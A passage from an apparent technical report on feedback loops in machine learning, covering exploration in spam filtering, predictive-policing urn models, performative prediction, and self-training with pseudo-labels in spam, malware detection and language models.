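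The filter can instead explore by delivering the next message of a kind after blocking m of them, to learn whether that kind is spam. It blocks at most m legitimate messages before it discovers the legitimate kind. It delivers at most T/m spam messages, because each one follows m blocked messages of the same kind. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most m + T/m, which is smallest when m = √T, giving 2√T. For 10,000 messages, that is at most 200 mistakes instead of 10,000.

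No filter can do much better than this. Suppose the mail consists of √T kinds with √T messages each, and only one kind is legitimate. A filter that tests nearly every kind delivers nearly √T spam messages. If the filter is unlikely to test some kind, that kind may be the legitimate one, and then the filter will probably block all √T of its messages.

In general, when one of the candidate rules is correct, the best possible expected number of mistakes stays bounded, grows as √T or grows as T. Growth as √T never occurs with full feedback, so it results from seeing only one side. Exploration doesn't have to be random, though it was in nearly all the early algorithms. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a widely applicable method without randomness. Its mistakes grow at most as √(L·T·log T), where L is the *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force when feedback is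 full.

Exploring by delivering suspected spam annoys people, and some of that spam is dangerous. Hotmail used a gentler method, asking more than 200,000 volunteers to each label at most one of their own incoming messages a day. It chose the message at random, whether the filter had sent it to the inbox or to the junk folder. The sample still excluded mail from known spammers, which Hotmail deleted on arrival. An operator reviewing a full quarantine can also decide what to look at first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the learner chooses the order of the examples.

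### Patrols and recorded crime

One-sided feedback does more damage when a system uses what it found last time to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police officers to places where past records predict crime. The officers can record only the crimes they see where the software sent them, and those records train the next prediction.

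The model is an urn with red balls for region A and black balls for region B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the region of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime, which happens with probability λ_A in region A and λ_B in region B, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each region's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

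If both regions have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles on a random number whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so two identical regions could end up with 80% and 20% of the patrols.

If the rates differ, let p be the current share of red balls. The next ball added is red with probability

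pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

With λ_A = 10%, λ_B = 11% and p = 50%, this probability is 47.6%, which happens to be A's correct share. But once p has fallen to 47.6%, the probability is 45.2%. It is below p for every p between 0 and 1, so in the limit A gets no patrols.

The model can take a very long time to approach this limit. Apart from random variation, the number of red balls grows as the number of black balls to the power 10/11. From an equal start, the black balls would have to multiply about 30-billion-fold before A's share fell to a tenth. The 10% and 11% example therefore proves the direction of the drift, but no real police department would exist long enough to reach the limit. Convergence is faster when the two rates differ more or the model forgets old data sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two regions of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day,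 and gave each ball a 1% probability of disappearing per round. The busier region should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged on sending all of them there.

Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols, so including them reduces the error in the estimate. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports cannot remove the error entirely, but in the 10% and 11% example the remaining error is small. If reports count as much as the officers' own records, the formula for the limit gives A 46.4% of the patrols, instead of the 47.6% that would be proportional to its crime rate. This assumes that residents of both regions report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that residents don't.

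A predictive policing system can correct for its own patrol decisions by discarding records in proportion to patrols. Suppose areas A and B have crime rates λ_A and λ_B, and A gets 90% of the patrols. The system drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. It then keeps records from A at a rate of 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 = 0.09λ_A and from B at a rate of 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9 = 0.09λ_B, so the remaining records reflect the crime rates. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, filtering the input this way brought the patrols to roughly the right shares, with a lot of noise.

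Survey statisticians get the same effect by weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. A spam filter could do the same. If a user reads her whole inbox and a random 2% of her spam folder, each correction from the folder represents about 50 errors. If she never opens the folder, there are no corrections from it to weight. The police correction fails for the same reason in a region that police never patrol.

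### Performative prediction

In the urn model, only the records change while the crime rates stay fixed, but often the world changes as well. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then jams because so many drivers take it. They trace the mathematical study of such cases to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

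Its main ingredient is a *distribution map* D, which gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that arrives after the operator deploys a model with weights θ. The same weights always produce the same distribution, whatever the operator deployed before. This assumption simplifies spam considerably, since spammers remember what worked.

In *repeated retraining*, the operator deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ) and fits new weights to it:

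θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ)

Here z is an example with its label and ℓ is the loss. Weights are *performatively stable* if this step returns them unchanged, meaning that no other weights do better on the data that the stable weights produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the weights move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured as the average distance that the data has to travel.
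- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. If an example moves by one unit, the gradient of its loss changes by at most β.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, a minimum for how steeply its bowl curves upwards. The steeper the bowl, the less its lowest point moves when the gradient changes.

In the proof, moving the deployed weights by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the gradient by at most εβ, so the next weights move by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point.

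If the ratio exceeds 1, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 paper. The model forecasts a number between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most ½, and 0 if the forecast is higher. A forecast of 0 produces the outcome 1, so the retrained model forecasts 1, which produces the outcome 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. A spammer who has two templates and always sends whichever one the filter currently lets through would produce much the same pattern. A tiny change in one of the filter's weights can push a whole campaign across the threshold, in which case ε may be very large.

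### Retraining on accepted cases

The convergence proof also assumes that the operator sees the labels of all the data in D(θ). *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops this assumption. Its main example is a lender who sees every applicant's details but learns whether an applicant repays only if their score reaches a threshold. If the lender retrains only on applicants who reach the threshold, a single update can put the weights as far from the correct ones as the permitted range allows.

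The proof uses a case in which nobody reacts to the model and every applicant would repay. 90% of applicants have the feature x = −1 and 10% have x = +1. The model has one weight θ between 0 and B, and it accepts applicants whose score θx is at least 0. With everybody's labels, the best weight is 0, which accepts everyone, because a positive weight would raise the predicted chance of repayment for the 10% but lower it for the 90%. But a lender who starts with any positive weight rejects the 90% and sees labels only for applicants with x = +1, all of whom repay. A larger weight always fits that data better, so retraining pushes the weight to B and keeps it there. The lender goes on rejecting the 90% and never sees a label that contradicts the model. Even a contrived counterexample like this one, with a single weight that can't be negative, is enough to disprove a general guarantee.

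For the rejected applicants, Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against a worst case within a range of possible repayment rates. The range comes from accepted applicants with similar details, assuming that the repayment rate changes by at most L per unit of difference between applicants. If εβ/γ < 1 and the largest gap that this approach leaves in any one update is κ, the weights end up within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the true stable point, though they may keep moving inside that distance.

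In a simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method ended 0.212 from the stable point, closer than the alternatives, including training on accepted applicants only. Setting L 50% too high raised this distance to 0.282, but the average loss stayed at 0.336. The method's weakness is that it needs L, which the main simulations supplied. A lender with a fixed threshold cannot work out L from accepted applicants alone, because repayment rates among rejected applicants might behave differently. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimated L from data, they used a small group of applicants whom the lender accepted at random, so the estimate also depended on exploration.

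### A signal that the model does not influence

Perdomo's condition requires the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows it to be large but assumes that it takes a simple form. After the operator deploys the model fₜ, the average target for an input x is

αf*(x) + βfₜ(x)

Here f* is the *stable signal*, the part of the target that the model does not influence, and α is its strength. β is the strength of the feedback from the model's own predictions and is unrelated to the smoothness constant above. In Hardt's example, f* is the quality of a video and fₜ is the watch time that a platform predicts for it. The platform displays videos with high predicted watch times more prominently, so people watch them longer. A spam filter has a similar effect if users tend to trust its classification when they label a message.

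The next model minimises the squared error plus a penalty δf(x)², which discourages large predictions. For one input with average target m, the best prediction a minimises

(a − m)² + δa²

The derivative, 2(a − m) + 2δa, is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). Putting αf* + βfₜ in place of m gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

The calculation treats each input separately, so it still holds if deployment changes how common each input is, as long as every input still occurs. Setting fₜ₊₁ equal to fₜ gives the fixed point of retraining, αf*/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the difference between the classifier and this fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges if |β| < 1 + δ.

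The table shows three cases with α = 0.2, starting from a model that predicts zero everywhere. The entries are multiples of f*.

| Feedback β | Penalty δ | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.19 | about 9,100 | none |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With β = 1.2, the feedback is six times as strong as the signal, but a penalty of 1 is enough to make retraining settle on a multiple of f*. This illustrates Hardt's main result, that retraining with a suitable penalty recovers the direction of the stable signal, however strong the feedback is.

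It does not recover the scale. A video platform may only need the ranking, but a spam filter also needs the scale because it compares scores with a threshold. If a message has f* = 0.6 and the threshold is 1, the filter in the first row ends up with a score of 1.2 and blocks it. The filter in the third row ends up with 0.15 and delivers it.

The operator can work out the scale from three successive models. In the third row, the first three models are 0, 0.10 and 0.16 times f*. The second change is 0.6 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ = 2 gives β = 1.2. The operator can then solve for αf* directly. But this works only if α and β stay constant, and spammers have good reason to change them. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer gives β if α and β change over time.

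Feedback can even make the ranking wrong if it is stronger for some inputs than for others. For example, with no penalty, a message with αf* = 0.20 and feedback of 0.5 settles at a score of 0.20/(1 − 0.5) = 0.40, while one with αf* = 0.15 and feedback of 0.8 settles at 0.15/(1 − 0.8) = 0.75, so their order reverses.

If α is zero, the recursion becomes fₜ₊₁ = βfₜ/(1 + δ), which no longer contains f*, so the model has no way to learn f*. If β is positive and less than 1 + δ, all predictions shrink towards zero. If β equals 1 + δ, the model stays where it started and keeps all its errors. If β is larger, the errors grow. A classifier that trains only on its own pseudo-labels, with no penalty, is the case α = 0 and β = 1.

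A positive α helps only to the extent that f* is worth recovering. The theory defines f* as the part of the target that doesn't depend on the model, which may differ from the truth. For example, users who report newsletters as spam because they can't find the unsubscribe link will do so under any filter, so f* includes their mistake.

How fast retraining recovers the signal depends on whether old data is discarded. Hardt analyzes this for language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. If 10% of each new training set is real text and the latest model generated the rest, the error falls by a tenth each round, and so falls tenfold in 22 rounds. If the developers instead add the same mixture to a growing pool and discard nothing, the error after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−0.1), so cutting it tenfold requires multiplying the number of rounds by ten billion. The pool, like SpamBayes's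 word counts, weights old data the same as new.

### Stable does not mean accurate

Suppose an operator can choose between a lenient spam filter and a strict one. Spammers write plainly while the lenient filter is in use, but disguise their messages once the operator switches to the strict one.

| | Error of the lenient filter | Error of the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Mail that arrives under the lenient filter** | 10% | 5% |
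| **Mail that arrives under the strict filter** | 40% | 30% |

An operator who starts with the lenient filter sees that the strict one would have made half as many errors on the same mail, and switches. The error rate then rises to 30%. Switching back looks even worse, because the lenient filter would get 40% of the disguised mail wrong. So the strict filter is performatively stable, although the operator had a lower error rate before the switch.

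The lenient filter is *performatively optimal*, meaning that no other filter would have a lower error on the mail that its own use brings in. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is easier to check, because the operator only has to retrain once and see whether the weights change. To show that a model is optimal, the operator has to know what data every other model would have brought in. Under stronger assumptions the stable point is close to the optimal one, but Farina and Perdomo mention known cases in which the stable point has the highest error.

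### From low regret to stability

Farina and Perdomo also show that operators can reach a form of stability without Perdomo's condition. The operators run any algorithm with low regret, in the sense of the previous section, on data that changes in response to each new set of weights. After T rounds, they keep all the weights θ₁, …, θ_T and deploy a *mixture*, which picks one of them at random each time. On the data the mixture produces, no fixed weights would do better than the mixture by more than Regret/T in expectation.

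The regret bounds require no assumption about how people react, because they cover an adversary who sees the weights before choosing the loss. A population that reacts to the weights is a special case of this adversary. The remaining sampling noise averages to zero. For gradient descent with convex losses, and with gradients and distances between weights of at most 1, the gap is at most 0.0015 after a million rounds.

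In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round brings the forecasts close to ½. The mixture is nearly optimal in this example, as well as nearly stable. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depends on every model deployed so far, as it would if spammers remembered earlier models. In that case, the guarantee covers the average over the whole sequence of models.

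The guarantee applies to the mixture, but most operators would deploy the latest weights. It also doesn't ensure a low error rate. With the two filters above, the strict one does better on each day's mail whichever filter is in use, so any algorithm with low regret will end up using the strict filter almost all the time, which leads to the 30% error rate.

Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean endless retraining. The police urn has a different kind of runaway loop. It settles into sending every patrol to one region, where all the new records match the prediction. The reduction also assumes that the algorithm can compute its loss in every round, which requires a label for every message, including those in a folder that nobody opens.

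## Learning from labels the classifier gives itself

If nobody labels the messages in an unopened folder, a filter can label them itself and train on the result. In its usual form, self-training repeats four steps:

1. The current classifier predicts a label for every new input, with a confidence for each prediction.
2. The system keeps the predictions whose confidence reaches a threshold τ and drops the others.
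3. It updates the classifier on the inputs it kept, using the predictions as labels.
4. The updated classifier labels the next batch.

A classifier can learn from labels it produced itself, because an unfamiliar feature can gain weight from the familiar features it appears with. The earlier filter, trained on 1,000 emails of each kind, gives "invoice" a score of 0.10. Suppose that 150 of the 200 fake invoices also ask for gift cards, which the filter already associates with spam. It confidently labels those 150 as spam and leaves the other 50 out of training. Training on the 150 raises the score for "invoice" to 0.61, close to the 0.66 that correct labels for all 200 would have produced. Fake invoices that don't mention gift cards now get a higher spam score too.

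If the spammers avoid familiar spam words, the same four steps do harm. The filter lets all 200 messages through and learns them as legitimate. It now has 1,200 legitimate emails on record, 290 of which contain "invoice", so the word's score becomes

12,000 / (12,000 + 290,000) = 0.04

The score has fallen when it should have risen. The update lowers the message score of a fake invoice whose only other informative word is "attached" from 0.07 to 0.04. The next batch therefore passes the confidence test more easily than the first did, which is how self-poisoning builds up. It also slows repair, since bringing "invoice" up to 0.66 then takes about 870 correctly labelled fakes instead of 200.

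The confidence threshold doesn't help in this example, because the filter was confident from the start. A threshold removes errors only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on malware detection, plots the confidence of neural networks on Windows and Android programs. Correct predictions generally had higher confidence than wrong ones, but some wrong predictions had high confidence too.

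### Letting fixed rules supply the labels

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, avoids part of this problem. It gives each message points for the hand-written rules it triggers, and it also has a component that learns word statistics, much as SpamBayes does. With *auto-learning*, messages with extreme scores train this component automatically. By default, a message that scores below 0.1 trains it as legitimate mail, one that scores above 12.0 trains it as spam, and the filter learns nothing from messages in between. To count as spam for training, a message also needs at least 3 points from its header and 3 from its body, although the author of a very reliable rule can waive this requirement.

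SpamAssassin decides the label using a score that leaves out the points from the learned word statistics. Suppose those statistics have wrongly pushed "invoice" down to 0.04. In pure self-training, this low value helps the next fake invoice get a legitimate label. In SpamAssassin, it doesn't affect the score that decides the label, so one wrong label doesn't lead to the next in the usual way. In Hardt's formula from the previous section, the feedback β is close to zero and the rules provide the stable signal f*.

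But here f* is only the output of the rules, so the word statistics reproduce the rules' mistakes. A fake invoice that triggers no rule scores 0, which is below 0.1, so the filter learns it as legitimate mail. Two hundred such messages lower "invoice" to 0.04, just as in pure self-training, and another two hundred lower it to 0.03. The two thresholds are also very unequal. The filter learns a message as spam only if it scores more than 12 points, but learns it as legitimate if it triggers no rules. Since anyone can download SpamAssassin, a spammer can check whether a message triggers any rules before sending it.

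Auto-learning also uses only the messages that the rules classify most decisively. The filter never learns from a message with 5 points, where word statistics might be most useful, unless a person labels it.

One option, which is off by default, stops the filter from learning from a message when the word statistics already firmly agree with its label. In the example, this would keep further fake invoices from lowering the score once the word statistics firmly classed them as legitimate, but it would not undo the earlier damage.

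### A theorem for gradual change

Under some conditions, self-training provably follows a drifting stream. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, consider data that arrives in stages with distributions P₀, P₁, …, P_T. The classifier gets labelled examples from P₀ and only unlabelled ones from the later stages. At each stage it labels the new examples, trains on those labels and moves on. From weights θ and a set S of unlabelled examples, one round produces

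θ′ = the weights that minimise the average of ℓ(score of x under θ′, predicted class of x under θ) over x in S

The classifier is a weighted sum with a threshold, and the Euclidean norm of its weight vector is at most R. The loss ℓ is the *ramp loss*, which is 1 − m clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where m is the score times the label (+1 or −1). A misclassified example has a loss of 1, so the error rate is never higher than the average loss.

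The theorem has four main assumptions:

- **Small steps.** From one stage to the next, no example has to move further than ρ, where ρ is less than 1/R. More precisely, for each class there is a way to turn the old distribution into the new one without moving any example further than this. The smallest distance for which this is possible is the *Wasserstein-infinity distance*. The number 1/R is the margin that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the data.
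- **Equal class proportions.** The share of spam is the same at every stage.
- **Separable classes.** At every stage, some permitted weights have a loss of at most α*. They can be different weights each time.
- **Low initial loss.** The first classifier has a loss of at most α₀ on P₀, where α₀ is at least α*.

The examples at each stage must also be independent draws and not too large on average. Then, after T rounds, the loss is at most

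β^(T+1) · (α₀ + sampling error), with β = 2/(1 − ρR)

and the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples per stage.

The proof uses the fact that an example on the correct side, at least 1/R from the boundary, stays there if it moves by less than 1/R. The old classifier therefore labels most of the new data correctly, and training on those labels restores the margin. Examples that started too close to the boundary may cross it and get wrong labels, and these errors make the loss grow.

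If each step is a tenth of the margin, so that β is 2.2, and data is unlimited, an initial loss of 1% gives a bound of 24% after three rounds, 54% after four and over 100% after five, when it no longer guarantees anything. Starting from a loss of 0.1% extends the guarantee by three rounds. The guarantee lasts indefinitely only for a classifier that starts with zero loss on perfectly separable data.

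The loss can in fact grow exponentially, as the bound allows. Kumar and colleagues construct data that meets all the assumptions, with unlimited unlabelled examples, on which the loss can double every two rounds. Starting from 1%, it reaches at least 50% after 14 rounds. Even if the data doesn't drift, a round of self-training can double the loss, though the loss after T rounds is then at most (T + 1)α₀. They conclude that a bound without exponential growth needs either further assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, and they think a better algorithm is unlikely. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) and He, Wang and colleagues (2024) have since improved the analysis. He, Wang and colleagues find that the error bound is smallest when the intermediate stages are equally spaced along the shortest path from the first distribution to the last.

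The limit R on the weights and the use of "hard" labels (+1 or −1) both matter a great deal in this method. Without the limit, the classifier can bring the loss on its own labels to zero by multiplying all its weights by a large number, which changes none of its predictions. This resembles the case in the previous section where a model that trains only on its own predictions stays where it started. With the limit, the classifier has to leave room on both sides of its boundary, so the boundary moves into the gap between the two groups of examples. The new information comes from the positions of the unlabelled examples. If the classifier trains to reproduce its own probabilities instead of hard labels, its present weights are already optimal, so it may never change.

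Kumar and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on labelled digits rotated by at most 5 degrees, then had it classify digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

| Method | Rotated digits | Yearbook portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final stage only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all later stages pooled together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
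| Self-training stage by stage | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The portraits are real photographs of American high-school students, which the network sorted by gender. The labelled ones date from 1905 to 1935 and the final ones from 1969 to 1973. Going stage by stage also helped with the portraits, but much less than on the artificial rotation. A separate test on the digits examined the two details, using explicit regularization in place of the limit R. Explicit regularization here means standard techniques that restrain a network's training. Stage-by-stage accuracy was 83.8% with this regularization and hard labels, 45.8% without the regularization, and 44.1% with soft labels.

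### Where an opponent breaks the assumptions

Another of these experiments comes closer to the way spam changes. The first and last stages were the same as before, but each stage in between replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, rather than turning the digits gradually. Each stage therefore had almost the same mix of digits as the one before. Self-training stage by stage reached only 33.5%, no better than going straight to the final stage.

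Spam campaigns often use a new template in a few messages and then in thousands. Fake invoices, for example, don't develop gradually from raffle emails, so there are no intermediate messages for the filter to follow.

| Assumption | How a spammer can break it |
|---|---|
| Small steps | Switch to a new template |
| Equal class proportions | Send five times as much spam in one week |
| Separable classes | Copy a genuine invoice word for word |
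| Low initial loss | Probe for the few kinds of spam that the filter misses, then send mostly those |
| Independent examples | Send thousands of near-identical messages |

The first of these is very easy to break. Replacing "prize" with "pr1ze" removes one word feature and adds another, which moves the message by √2, or about 1.4. The theorem covers this only if the margin is larger than 1.4, and the margin in the earlier perceptron example was 0.5. In the fourth row, the spammer leaves the initial loss unchanged but makes it a poor description of later mail.

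Breaking an assumption removes the guarantee, but self-training may still work. If one message in a million moves too far, the distance between the two stages exceeds the limit, yet the filter will barely get worse. By contrast, the data on which the loss doubles every two rounds satisfies every assumption. An opponent who could make the data change in this way could make the loss large, given enough rounds. However, a spammer controls only one of the two classes, and it is unclear whether that is enough to produce such changes.

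### Malware detectors that label their own data

The longest record of self-training against real opponents comes from malware detection. *DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an Android malware detector that updates itself without true labels after its initial training. The weighted vote of its five linear models provides the pseudo-label. When a model disagrees too much with the vote, the system updates that model to bring it closer to the vote.

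Xu and colleagues trained it on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. They report an F1 score of 95.27%, which declined by an average of only 1.06% per year. (The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of malicious apps that the detector catches, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives.)

Those results did not hold up when Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) tested DroidEvolver more realistically in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. After they removed sources of bias from the original evaluation, performance soon fell as the model, in their words, "poisons itself". They traced this to flaws in how DroidEvolver generates its pseudo-labels and trains on them. They proposed a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, and still considered pseudo-labels promising if designers take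 great care to avoid this self-poisoning.

According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), one bias was an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps. Just over half of the apps in the original DroidEvolver dataset were malicious. The ratio affects the quality of the pseudo-labels as well as the score. In one of the ADAPT tests, 4% of the apps were malicious, and a frozen detector caught 34.4% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.66% of the harmless apps. About a third of its alarms were therefore false. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 2% would be false if half of the apps were malicious. A detector whose malware labels are reliable enough to train on in a balanced dataset can therefore produce many wrong labels when malware is rare.

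DroidEvolver++ did not solve the problem either. In the *MORPH* experiments, on Android apps from 2019 to 2021, updating its models on pseudo-labels lowered their F1 score by 2.65% compared with leaving them frozen. Its average score was 23.3%, against 53.8% for MORPH, a neural network that also trains on pseudo-labels. Little of that difference comes from self-training, though. Pseudo-labels improved MORPH's network by only about 4%, so a frozen network would have scored around 50%, still far above DroidEvolver++.

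MORPH accepts malware predictions as labels at a confidence of 0.6 or more, because new malware tends to get lower confidence, but for harmless apps it accepts only the most confident predictions. It also keeps the original labelled data, which makes up half of every training batch. Some self-poisoning still appeared towards the end of the test period. Alam, Fieblinger and their coauthors acknowledge that if a new malware family is too different from the old ones, the network labels none of it correctly, and then only human labels help.

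ADAPT, by two of the same researchers, adjusts its confidence thresholds every month. For each class, the new threshold is

λ · (average confidence this month) + (1 − λ) · (base threshold)

If the base threshold for malware is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and the detector's average confidence on malware falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to 0.8. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the detector would train on hardly any of the malware that had changed. ADAPT also creates training examples by swapping some features between examples of the same class. Another technique, *mixup*, blends pairs of examples and their labels, which makes the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

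The table gives average F1 scores for ADAPT with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The "true labels" column is for monthly retraining with correct labels.

| Dataset and test period | Frozen | ADAPT | True labels | DroidEvolver++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android), July 2020 to December 2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 34.7% |
| APIGraph (Android), July 2013 to December 2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% | 42.3% |
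| BODMAS (Windows), April to September 2020 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| EMBER (Windows), February to December 2018 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 76.9% |
| PDF files, six weeks in 2012 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 60.8% |

On the two Android datasets, where drift did the most damage, ADAPT achieved about half the improvement that true labels would have given on one and about a third on the other. It did this without new human labels for retraining, but it still missed 56.6% of the malware on Drebin. On EMBER, ADAPT beat retraining with true labels, probably because that retraining did not use ADAPT's extra examples and mixup. Those techniques, rather than the pseudo-labels, may also explain some of ADAPT's gains on other datasets. Alam and colleagues did use some true labels to choose ADAPT's thresholds and other settings, from several months of data after the initial training period.

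Other self-training methods in the same comparison failed badly on some datasets. Adaptive Random Forest, a set of decision trees that updates online, raised false alarms on 91.8% of the harmless files in EMBER and missed 80% of the malware in the PDF files.

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) uses one model to produce pseudo-labels and another to detect malware. The first model turns each Windows program into a small grey image and trains on labelled old programs and unlabelled new ones together, so that it learns features both groups share. The system then drops low-confidence labels and programs that look unusual for their predicted class, keeping over 55% of the new programs. The second model trains on these and the old labelled programs, but represents each program as a graph of the paths its instructions can take.

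Li and Bertino's main test used programs from March to December 2024. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. LFreeDA improved accuracy by up to 12.6% and F1 by up to 11.1% over no adaptation, and came within 4% and 3.4%, respectively, of training with all the true labels. It did about as well as an earlier method that used 300 labelled new programs. It worked best with at least 244 examples of each class, and did worse on another dataset where some classes had very few. LFreeDA also assumes that no new class appears. This matters little when the only classes are "malicious" and "harmless", but it seriously limits a system that has to identify the malware family.

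These results may be weak evidence about long chains of self-training. In Li and Bertino's description of a monthly update, analysts have already labelled the earlier months, and only the latest month needs pseudo-labels. Wrong pseudo-labels last for one round before true labels replace them. ADAPT's chains are much longer, up to five and a half years on APIGraph. In all these experiments, however, the malware authors had finished their work before the detector saw it, so none could respond to how the detector labelled its own data.

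### Language models that learn from their own text

The malware results show that self-training can go wrong, but they don't show that the loop is the cause, because a poor pseudo-label does harm even if it never leads to another one. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), separated the two effects in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. They studied language models rather than the kind of classifier this report covers. A language model predicts the next *token* of a text (a word or part of a word) and writes by repeatedly choosing from its own predictions.

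The models in the main experiments also change some of their weights during use. After every chunk of 1,024 tokens, they take one gradient step that makes the chunk easier to predict. Each run began with about 8,000 tokens from a book, and the model then wrote 105 chunks of its own. At 15 points in the run, Luo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted later passages from the same book, then restored its earlier state so the measurement didn't affect the run.

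In the *closed loop*, the model writes a chunk of text, updates on it and writes the next chunk with the new weights. In the control runs, the model also writes and reads its own text but discards the updates. The harm is the increase in prediction loss in the closed loop minus the increase in the control, measured in *nats*. One extra nat means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

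The harm was 3.01 nats for a model labelled 125M (for its roughly 125 million weights), 6.00 for one labelled 760M and 0.40 for one labelled 3B, which means probabilities were lower by factors of about 20, 400 and 1.5. These results do not show whether larger models are safer, because the harm first rises and then falls with size, and because Luo and colleagues trained the two smaller models themselves but took the third ready-made. The closed loop and the control stayed close together for roughly the first 8,000 generated tokens, so a short test would have missed the harm.

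To test whether model-written text is bad training material in itself, Luo and colleagues used *fixed generation*, in which a frozen copy of the model writes all the text and a second copy reads it and updates on it. The second copy still trains on model-written text after every chunk, but its updates no longer affect what it reads next. The harm fell by 98.3% to 0.052 nats for the 125M model, and by 98.8% to 0.073 nats for the 760M model. Smaller updates do not explain the difference, because the weights moved further from their starting point under fixed generation than in the closed loop.

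Fixed generation also changes the text. By the end of the closed loop, the model was repeating itself almost constantly, whereas the frozen copy hardly repeated itself at all. *Recorded replay* therefore holds the text constant. Luo and colleagues saved the degraded text from a closed loop and gave it to a model that had adapted to different books, once without updates and once with them, starting from the same state each time. For the 125M model, reading the text without updating raised the loss by 1.606 nats over a control, because the model bases its predictions partly on what it has just read. With updates, the loss rose by 3.874 nats, so the weight changes added 2.268 nats. For the 3B model, they added 0.193 nats.

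A third comparison measured the effect of single updates. Two identical copies of the 125M model processed the same chunk, and only one kept the update. In the closed loop, keeping it lowered the loss on that chunk by an average of 0.035 nats but raised the loss on the next human-written passage by 0.038. That increase grew from 0.006 early in the runs to 0.113 late in them. Under fixed generation, the increase was only 0.002.

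Most runs were fine, but a few went badly wrong and did not recover, which the averages don't show. In a related test on whole passages, the added loss from updating on late passages averaged 0.75 nats, but the median was below 0.01. Only 12 of 72 measurements exceeded half a nat, and all 12 came from 4 of the 24 recorded texts.

The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues repeated the closed loop with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model rather than one of these specially trained models, using a standard optimisation method. The harm was 1.23 nats at one step size but indistinguishable from zero at a step size ten times smaller. Updating on human-written text improved the model's predictions at both step sizes.

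None of these figures apply to a spam filter. A language model in a closed loop generates all of its later training text, while a self-training filter only labels messages that other people write, so the filter has no direct counterpart to the collapse into repetition. It affects the messages themselves only if spammers react to it.

The experimental design does carry over. An operator can let a frozen copy of the filter label the incoming mail, train a second copy on those labels, and compare that copy with a filter that trains on its own labels. If the self-training filter does worse on messages that people have labelled, the feedback loop is causing the damage. Measuring how often the filter agrees with its own labels can't reveal this damage. After learning 200 fake invoices as legitimate, the filter agrees with its labels more than before, much as the language model got better at predicting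 its own chunk while getting worse at the book.

A frozen labeller can't adapt to drift, a drawback the language-model experiment doesn't show because it had no drift. In the rotated-digits experiment, the original network classified only 31.9% of the final digits correctly, so most of its labels for them would have been wrong. Self-training reached 87.9% because each updated network labelled the next stage, which fixed generation doesn't allow.

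## Neural networks that adapt to unlabelled inputs

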